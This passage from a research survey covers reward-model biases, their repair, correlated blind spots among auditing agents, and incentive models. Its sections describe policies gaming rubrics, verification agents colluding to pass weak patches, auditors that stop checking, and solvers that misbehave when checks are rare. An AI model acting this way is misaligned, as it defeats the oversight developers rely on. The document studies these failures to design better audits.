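The results were better for GRM. Shinoda and colleagues used it to label preference data, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on that data. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 41.9% with the edited reward model and 37.5% with the original. The plain length penalty raised the adjusted rate further, to 44.5%. However, it lowered the unadjusted rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, while neuron editing raised that rate to 50.1%. A language model judged the responses, and neuron editing covers only the five features the researchers chose in advance.

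Another approach removes a direction that is spread across many neurons. *One Bias After Another* builds such a direction from pairs of answers. For length, the researchers average the reward model's activations over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the difference to length one. If p is this direction and h is the list of activations for a new answer, the edited activations are

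h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the edit removes the entire component of h in the direction of p. For example, if h is (3, 2) and p is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 2). The reward model's last layer then computes the score from h′.

The right edit strength varies between reward models. In a test of whether a reward model prefers confident labels on correct answers, the full-strength edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, because that model's preference for confidence already carried useful information. At half strength, that model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

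After the edits, overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 was between 69.3% and 70.1%, compared with 70.1% before. The researchers counted an edited model as no worse than the original if it lost less than five points. That margin is generous, since only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses were at most 0.8 points.

### Biases that persist in leading reward models

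These edits are still needed because better training data has not solved the problem. *One Bias After Another* found that all five reward models it tested, four of them close to the state of the art at the time, preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the researchers added that phrase to correct answers instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

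A repair can overshoot, as happened with length. Developers of several newer reward models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of those models now penalise length, so making a correct answer wordier makes them more likely to choose a short wrong one instead. Removing the length direction reduced the error in the newer models and in an older one that still favoured long answers.

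Sycophancy was harder to fix. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The same activations seem to carry both the bias and useful information, so an audit team might confirm such a flaw and still be unable to correct it without making the model worse in other ways.

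The preference for particular models' writing styles was also hard to correct with simple methods. It was weak on average, with correlations around 0.1, but the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

### Rewriting the judge's criteria during training

When the reward comes from an LLM judge, a developer can change the judge's rubric (its written scoring criteria) without changing its parameters. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) automates this with Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). A second language model, the meta-reward model, reads samples of the policy's answers, the judge's scores and the current rubric. It looks for loopholes and poor scoring, writes a refined rubric for each sample, and merges these into one, which the judge uses from the next training step on.

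In the essay-writing experiment, this happened every 10 batches, about 40 times in all. The policy was a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and both the judge and the meta-reward model had either 32 or 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged the final essays in 10,000 head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained with a 72-billion-parameter meta-reward model beat those trained with fixed prompts, including a prompt written by experts and one that GPT-4o had refined beforehand.

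MPO repairs the reward while the policy is training, so it can react to exploits that nobody predicted. But the policy may practise an exploit for up to 10 batches before the rubric changes, and a new rubric takes effect without the regression tests that the Flywheel requires. The rewritten rubrics tended to add criteria and raise the maximum score. Kim and colleagues train on the raw total, so the reward may rise only because more points are available. A larger scale also weakens the drift penalty, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

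*MetaRubric* (2026) changes its rubric less often, only between training stages. Each update gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing its core meaning.

A model can also attack a rubric before the policy trains on it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have a model write a medical task with a rubric, then produce two answers: one that games the rubric while being as useless as possible, and an honest attempt written without seeing the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics could be exploited.

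To repair a rubric, the model proposes new criteria. It keeps a reward criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a penalty criterion only if the exploit meets it and the honest answer doesn't. The system adopts the rewritten task and rubric if a fresh attack gains less than the last one did. Suppose the exploit scores 0.70 and the honest answer 0.60 before the repair, and the exploit scores 0.55 and the honest answer 0.65 after it. The exploit's lead has fallen from +0.10 to −0.10, so the system adopts the new rubric, although this is still short of the required margin. After two rounds, the task enters training even if the attack still succeeds.

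The honest answer is the standard of quality, but the same model writes it. If that answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, adding a criterion that separates it from the exploit will not make the rubric check for the interaction. Of the 12,147 exploits that Dai and colleagues classified, a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third depended on a loosely worded criterion.

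On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 10.9 points higher with the full system than with unrepaired tasks and rubrics. A version that revised tasks and rubrics in response to training, but had no adversary, scored only 2.7 points below the full system, so most of the gain did not come from the attacks.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

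A repair can succeed on its target and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points.

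| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, however, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the repair a success. When the policy was trained without the penalty (λ = 0), its confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. The experiment does not show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy, and it covers only one small policy.

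A plausible reason is that caveats take up words. Reward models already favour answers without hedging, and a length penalty strengthens that preference. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

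They call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that a fixed test set cannot rule it out, because the effect of a repair depends on which answers the policy tends to give. In an invented example, the reward model initially gives four kinds of answer the same score of 2, and the repair takes one point from the two long ones. Two developers then train different policies against the repaired model with β = 1.

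| Answer | Repaired score | Policy A before | Policy A after | Policy B before | Policy B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, padded, wrong | 1 | 40% | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Long, hedged, correct | 1 | 10% | 5% | 40% | 22% |
| Short, confident, correct | 2 | 45% | 66% | 20% | 29% |
| Short, confident, wrong | 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% | 44% |
| All correct answers | | 55% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

The same repair helps policy A and harms policy B. The repaired reward model would get the same result on a fixed set of test answers in both cases, even if the testers knew which answers were correct. Both policies also become more confident, which neither developer would notice by measuring only length.

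### Testing a repair on the policy it produces

Published corrections can fail in this way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the length regression that Shinoda and colleagues had used, applying it to best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But within prompts, where best-of-N makes its comparisons, all four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before, in the opposite direction. One reward model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 3.6 points.

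Removing a length direction from the activations did better in the same kind of test and still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair by optimising against the repaired reward model, through best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should measure whether the answers have improved, and also track length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the repair targeted. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure all the other biases, and five showed quality falling in at least one setting.

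An audit team therefore needs to attack a patch again after it passes its regression tests. In the Flywheel, the red team could train a short-lived policy against each new version of the reward model and add whatever the policy exploits to the verification queue. This test still covers only the features that someone thought to measure, so a policy could stay neutral on length, confidence and sycophancy while moving towards a bias that nobody was tracking.

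## Shared blind spots among auditing agents

A second attack on a repaired reward model helps only if it can find flaws the first one missed. Auditors that miss a flaw for the same reason share a blind spot, and adding more auditors of the same kind will not remove it. A second auditor is therefore more useful the less often it errs on the same cases as the first.

### What a second checker adds

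*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two programs that sort network-security alerts into four levels of severity were wrong on the same alerts. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The other looks up the five most similar past alerts and uses their labels. On 82,332 test alerts, the programs had error rates of 19.3% and 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3.8% of the alerts (0.193 × 0.197). Both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many.

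The chance that the second program errs when the first has erred is the joint error rate divided by the first program's error rate:

P(second wrong | first wrong) = 0.134 / 0.193 = 0.69.

When the first program is right, the second errs only (0.197 − 0.134) / (1 − 0.193) = 8% of the time. In 1,000 alerts, the first program makes 193 errors. If the second program's errors were independent of the first's, it would get 155 of those alerts right, but it got only 59 right.

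A simple model can estimate the share of flaws a larger team of auditors would miss. It assumes that all auditors miss the same share b of flaws, and that each independently misses any other flaw with probability q. Together, k auditors then miss a share b + (1 − b)q^k. In the triage study, one auditor missed 19.5% of flaws and two together missed 13.4%, which gives b = 0.129 and q = 0.076.

| Auditors | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
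|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 12.9% |
| 10 | Under 0.0001% | 12.9% |

Two of these auditors are equivalent to about 1.23 independent ones, because 0.195^1.23 = 0.134. Under this model, adding more auditors would never raise that figure above about 1.25. Real blind spots overlap to varying degrees, so a third auditor might add more than the model predicts.

### Errors that cause no disagreement

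Many systems send a case to a person for review when the agents disagree. The Alignment Flywheel could do something similar, since its prediction uncertainty may come from disagreement among several models. In the triage study, however, the two programs gave the same wrong severity on 9,722 alerts, about 88% of the alerts that both got wrong, so checking for disagreement could not have flagged any of these.

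McDonnell and colleagues' system uses the more severe rating when its two programs disagree. It still rated 1,793 alerts too low, and the programs had agreed on 90.6% of those. That percentage is high partly because the rule had already corrected most of the disagreements. Averaging the programs' predictions instead left about 3,950 alerts rated too low, and the programs had agreed on roughly 41% of those.

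The paper also argues that better checkers make the problem worse. A larger random forest was slightly more accurate (80.7% instead of 80.3%), but the two programs disagreed less often and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.584 to 0.612. The researchers had also changed the number of input features, so forest size may not explain the whole difference. On a second dataset, about hospital readmissions, the correlation rose only from 0.279 to 0.283, well within the margin of error.

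Neither task resembles auditing a reward model. The programs are not language models, their inputs are tables of measurements, and their errors include false alarms as well as missed dangers. The programs also learned from the same records and features. On the hospital data, joint errors were only 1.3 times as common as they would be if the programs erred independently, so the 69% figure should not be used as an estimate for auditing agents. An audit team could use the same calculation, but it would have to measure its own joint error rate.

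### How alike language models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity, κp, that corrects for this:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

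To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. The measure averages this over all questions. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then

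chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always answer with full confidence. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they agree on 76% of questions, κp is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. An older version of the measure counts only whether each model was right or wrong, and gives 0.61 for the two triage programs.

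Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Capable auditors from different companies may therefore share more blind spots than weak ones, although the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

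On HELM, this agreement rose by only 2 points when two models had the same developer, but by 13.5 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it added 6.6 points and having the same architecture added 7.6.

### Judges that overrate similar models

Similarity also affects how a model grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. After correcting for accuracy, judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model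 was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

A model acting as a judge tends to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. If a verification agent resembles the policy whose answers it checks, it could approve a bad answer for the same reason, and the reward model's high score for that answer would look justified.

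### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this overlap is excessive. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the paper by Kim and colleagues. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict, even if nothing else links them. The new analysis therefore includes the difficulty of each question:

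P(model is right) = Φ(a × ability + d),

where d is higher for easier questions, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. With difficulty included, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had checked for this and found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' correction also has a weakness, because it estimates difficulty from the answers of the same models it compares. They demonstrated this with models that predict people's incomes. When they compared only random forests, the errors looked unrelated, because any case the forests tended to get wrong counted as hard. Adding other kinds of model to the comparison made the forests' shared errors visible again. Jo and colleagues conclude that some excess correlation remains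 on the Hugging Face leaderboard and that the HELM data are inconclusive.

Nearly identical auditors could appear independent in a test that includes only them, because a flaw they all miss due to shared training could look like one that is hard for any auditor. The team misses the flaw in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one model family with another does little if the flaw is hard for all of them.

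In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a different correction. For each pair of models in a set of 38, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average, pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance, even when the two models were among the most dissimilar.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

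Software engineers have tried to gain reliability in a similar way, through N-version programming. Separate developers each write their own version of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 versions written by students at two universities. Each version had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

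Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

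About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. All the common faults the researchers examined affected programs from both universities, so using programmers from different institutions did not guarantee that they would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

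Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that extra versions may still help, but by less than independence predicts. The programs were also small, and the result might not extend to other tasks. Butler and Finelli later argued in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required failure rate is extremely low. An audit team that claims its agents almost never miss the same flaw would face the same difficulty.

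### Where an audit team's shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared blind spots is a common base model. A Flywheel team could run all five roles on one language model with different instructions, but those instructions wouldn't give the model new knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompt and sampling settings did not fix the lack of variety in one model's code. Different brand names don't guarantee different models either. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

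Shared preference data is another source of blind spots. If annotators preferred confident answers, a reward model and an auditing agent trained on those preferences may both overvalue confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, describe overlaps of this kind in Perplexity's Decider, a grading model. Its training data include human ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the test sets in their study, and its training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the LLM judges they compared it with. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell how much these overlaps contributed to the shared errors they found.

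Agents that follow the same norm specification will share its gaps. Rao and Callison-Burch gave several judges identical written criteria for essays, dialogues and other texts. On six of seven sets, the three LLM judges and another grading model, Jev, gave lower average ratings than people did. They may have done so because the human raters followed conventions missing from the criteria. This explanation is tentative, partly because the Decider read the same criteria and did not show the pattern as consistently.

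A hospital could ask two groups to write norms separately and then compare them. Knight and Leveson describe a software project that found errors by comparing two independent specifications before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different specification languages, so they were independent only in form. Asking one agent to restate a norm in three ways would have the same weakness.

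The fourth source, the shared record, can link the errors of agents that would otherwise differ. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of flaws independently, so together they miss 4%. If the second reads the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the share that both miss becomes

0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 12%.

A second auditor should record its verdict before seeing the first auditor's. Software that controls which log entries each agent can read, like Meta's LogAct, could enforce this. The agents would still share what they had learned from older entries.

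### Choosing different model families

Mixing model families helps most if the team measures how much their errors overlap. Tieman and Markou estimated diversity by compressing pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After a correction for how often each character occurs, shared error above chance was 0.167 among the least diverse pairs and 0.086 among the most diverse. Differences in the answers' meaning, measured in the usual way, had almost no relation to shared error.

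This could help a team shortlist auditors before it has a set of known flaws. But the relation was weak (a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning), and the tests used benchmark questions instead of audits. After shortlisting, the team could plant known flaws in a reward model and count how many both auditors in each pair miss. With 200 planted flaws and a 20% miss rate for each auditor, both would miss about 8 if their misses were independent, but about 28 if the second missed 69% of what the first missed. Such a test covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

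Even a diverse team can do worse than its best member if it decides by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often, so this figure does not show that some model usually knew the answer. In an audit, a flaw that only one agent reports is worth testing rather than dismissing by majority vote.

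### Different evidence and different kinds of checker

Agents can also examine different things. One might read the answers, another the reward model's activations, and a third the behaviour of a policy trained on its scores. McDonnell and colleagues attribute much of the overlap between their programs to shared features and training data, but they didn't test programs with different inputs.

Replacing the nearest-neighbour program with a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between classes, had opposite effects on the two tasks. On the security alerts, the error correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the share of alerts rated too low fell by 0.64 percentage points. On the hospital data, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and the share of cases rated too low rose by 3.1 points. A team therefore has to test each combination on its own task.

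Another reason for caution is that LLM judges often repeat the most confident errors of Jev and the Decider, even though these two return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges also repeated most of these errors.

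The human raters disagreed among themselves about many of Jev's supposed errors, so some may be matters of opinion. The Decider is also a fine-tuned language model, which makes it a weak test of checks that use no language model.

When a flaw has an exact test, ordinary programs differ more clearly from the auditing agents. A program that checks an equation gives the same result however confident the accompanying explanation sounds. Hidden unit tests can reject code that an LLM judge would accept. These checks also have blind spots, such as the keyword norm that misses "leave out the warfarin for a few days", and few exact tests exist for tact or flattery.

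### What people add

People's judgments seem to vary more than language models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on grading short answers, found that agreement among human graders on a question did not predict how well language models graded it.

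Both results suggest that people could catch some flaws that agents miss, but neither measured this in an audit. Bukharin and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they attacked reward models, people recognised many successful attacks that one LLM judge missed. However, people can also share the reward model's biases, because it is often trained on human comparisons.

To find shared blind spots, people need to see cases on which the agents agree. McDonnell and colleagues' system sends an analyst the alerts that both programs rate at the lowest severity but for which their combined prediction is still uncertain. This adds 6.8% of alerts to the analyst's work and lowers the share rated too low from 2.18% to 1.70%, assuming the analyst never errs.

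Reviewing only the cases where agents are uncertain will miss some shared errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the LLM judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors where Jev was most confident. People could find such errors by checking a random sample of the cases that every agent confidently passed, because the selection does not depend on any agent suspecting a flaw.

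## Collusion and weak incentives among auditing agents

Agents collude when they coordinate, explicitly or tacitly, against the interests of the party that assigned them to check one another. Similar auditors can also miss the same flaw without coordinating, and auditors can leave a flaw unreported because they gain more from staying silent.

In explicit collusion, the agents communicate. For example, a verification agent might agree to pass a refinement agent's weak patches if that agent never disputes its verdicts. In tacit coordination, neither agent proposes a deal, but each learns that if it is lenient, the other will be too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) takes this distinction from business, where some firms meet secretly to fix prices and others match each other's moves without meeting. An auditor can also stop checking without coordinating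 with any other agent.

Only explicit collusion requires agents with goals of their own, and the goal may be as ordinary as a high score on an assigned task. Tacit coordination requires agents that adapt to one another's behaviour, while failure to look requires only a training signal that favours it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. An audit team would therefore have to detect collusion from what its agents do.

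### A supervisor whom the worker can pay

Economists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a productive agent. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment, honest reports cost the owner little. The owner ties the worker's pay to the report and pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying.

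Hidden payments let the worker share some of his pay with the engineer in return for a clean report. In the extreme case, where the owner sees only that the pieces arrived, the reports become worthless and the owner would not hire an engineer. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than money.

A simplified condition shows when honest reporting pays. Suppose a report of faults costs the worker L, and each unit that he gives up in secret is worth k to the engineer. The owner pays a bonus B for each proven fault, rechecks a share q of the clean reports, and fines the engineer F for any fault that a recheck reveals. The worker would pay at most (1 − q)L for a clean report, because a recheck may expose him anyway. If both care only about average gains, the engineer does better by reporting honestly when

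B + qF > k(1 − q)L.

With L = 100, k = 0.8 and F = 200, the smallest sufficient bonus falls quickly as rechecks increase.

| Share of clean reports rechecked | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 10% | 52 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 30% | No bonus needed |

A bonus for faults also tempts the engineer to invent them. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion adds no cost for the principal when the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly evidence that the supervisor can hide but not fabricate. A verification agent's report is close to hard information when it submits a case that fails an exact test, but much less so when it gives its opinion that an answer is flattering.

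The worker might also pay the engineer not to inspect at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport. Rechecking clean reports helps with both, since in either case a faulty batch gets a clean report.

If supervisors are so easy to corrupt, the owner might prefer to inspect the pieces himself. But once the worker behaves well, the owner is tempted to save the cost of inspecting. Agarwal and colleagues cite Strausz's *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997) among works on this problem. A separately rewarded supervisor can restore the commitment to inspect, but also makes collusion possible.

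### How far the analogy carries over

In an audit team, the developer is the principal and the auditing agents are the supervisors. A reward model with fixed parameters only returns scores, so it cannot bargain. Collusion is more likely between two auditing agents, such as the one that writes patches and the one that checks them, or between an auditor and a policy that are trained together.

Much of Tirole's reasoning applies to such pairs, because the auditor knows more about each case than the developer does and can give lenient verdicts as favours. Tirole also argues that long relationships help coalitions hold, and he uses this to explain why some governments rely on independent, mobile corps of civil servants. A developer can prevent long relationships even more easily with software, by swapping auditors or clearing their memories between batches.

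The analogy fails on payment because an auditing agent has no wage and no job to lose. Its "bonus" is a training signal, which has no direct effect once the agent's parameters are fixed. Two copies of one model might also favour each other without any payment, leaving no bribe for a bonus to outbid. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

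Unlike employers, developers can run the same auditor on the same case a hundred times, with and without showing it another auditor's verdict, and compare the results.

### An auditor that stops looking

Agarwal and colleagues model a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to send each answer to a costly but decisive check. The solver gets some private benefit from a misleading answer, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that merely sound right. Let a be the probability of a check and g the probability that an answer is good. Then

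solver's gain from good behaviour = a × (reward if passed − reward if caught) − private benefit

auditor's gain from checking = catch reward − cost of a check − g × (catch reward + false-alarm penalty).

If an auditor is rewarded only for catching bad answers and loses some reward for each check, training teaches it to stop checking when bad answers become rare. Suppose it gains 1 per catch, loses 0.1 per check and has no penalty for false alarms. Each check then gains it 0.10 on average when 20% of answers are bad, but loses it 0.08 when only 2% are.

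The solver then adapts to how often the auditor checks. If it gets a benefit of 0.5 from misbehaving and loses 2 when caught, it comes out ahead on average by misbehaving whenever the auditor checks fewer than 25% of answers. The two agents' incentives balance only when 10% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 25%. Harsher punishment does not reduce the share of bad answers. If the solver loses 4 instead of 2 when caught, the auditor checks only 12.5% of answers and 10% are still bad. To bring that down to 1%, the developer would have to raise the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer from 1 to 10.

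Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Laboratory experiments with people partly support it. Agarwal and colleagues summarise them as showing that higher punishment reduces inspection, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Learning systems may never settle at the balance point either, and can circle around it.

An audit team could drift the same way without any training. If a blue team sent its attackers wherever they had recently confirmed the most breaches, it would gradually abandon the areas where flaws are rare, including those where a single flaw would be disastrous.

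### Adjusting the rewards from outside

Agarwal and colleagues address this by repeatedly changing the rewards. An outer loop picks one of eight reward profiles, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, and scores the result on separate tasks. The score is 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. The loop then chooses the next profile by Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours profiles that have scored well but still tries those whose value is uncertain.

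They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor writes one test meant to expose a bug, or stays silent. Over 80 rounds, the share of all samples that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% and 60.8% in two versions with fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone.

Most of the improvement came from the solver, which learned to decline problems it would probably have got wrong. When forced to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. Pairing auditors and solvers from different rounds also suggests that the solver contributed most of the improvement. The original pair scored −0.053 on the researchers' measure, and the final pair scored 0.213. Replacing only the original solver with the final one raised the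 score to 0.176, while replacing only the auditor raised it to 0.085.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the wrong-program rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that version, and it scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own measure.

It is also unclear how much the choice of profile mattered. The final estimated values of all eight profiles lay between 0.260 and 0.278, and none of the comparison methods switched profiles at random. Each method had a single training run.

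In one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor had almost stopped working by round 46, staying silent on 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming so common that the auditor had no incentive to check. That may be part of the reason, but about 60% of samples on the separate tasks were wrong programs at the end, so errors were still common.

The penalties for bad tests could explain the silence better. That profile gave 1 point for a catch and deducted 1 for a false alarm, 2 for an invalid test and 0.15 for a test that missed a bug. Silence scored 0 on a wrong program and 0.05 on a correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor sees 60 wrong programs and 40 correct ones. It catches 20 bugs, misses 40, raises 15 false alarms and writes 5 invalid tests. It scores 20 − 6 − 15 − 10 = −11, while a silent auditor scores 2. A mediocre auditor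 can therefore learn to stay silent even when errors are common.

### Several critics and hidden reviews

For audits with more than one critic, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending an answer to the decisive check when at least k critics flag it, but they did not test this rule. The table shows how the rule would work with five critics that err independently, each flagging 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. In the last column, each critic examines only half the answers, so it flags 30% of the bad ones.

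| Flags required (k) | Bad answers checked | Good answers checked | Bad answers checked if critics slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% | 83% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 47% |
| 3 | 68% | 1% | 16% |

Requiring two flags is a less attractive compromise if critics rely on one another to do the work. Raising k, the number of flags required, also makes collusion easier. If one flag is enough, all five critics must stay silent to protect a bad answer, but if the rule requires three, any three can protect it by staying silent. Agarwal and colleagues warn of free-riding and of cascades of false alarms when critics influence each other. They suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but concede that it may be hard to tell which ones did.

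They also propose hidden random reviews, which haven't been tested either. A judge, which could be a person, examines every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, and neither agent knows which answers are in the sample. An auditor can then no longer hide every error by never flagging anything.

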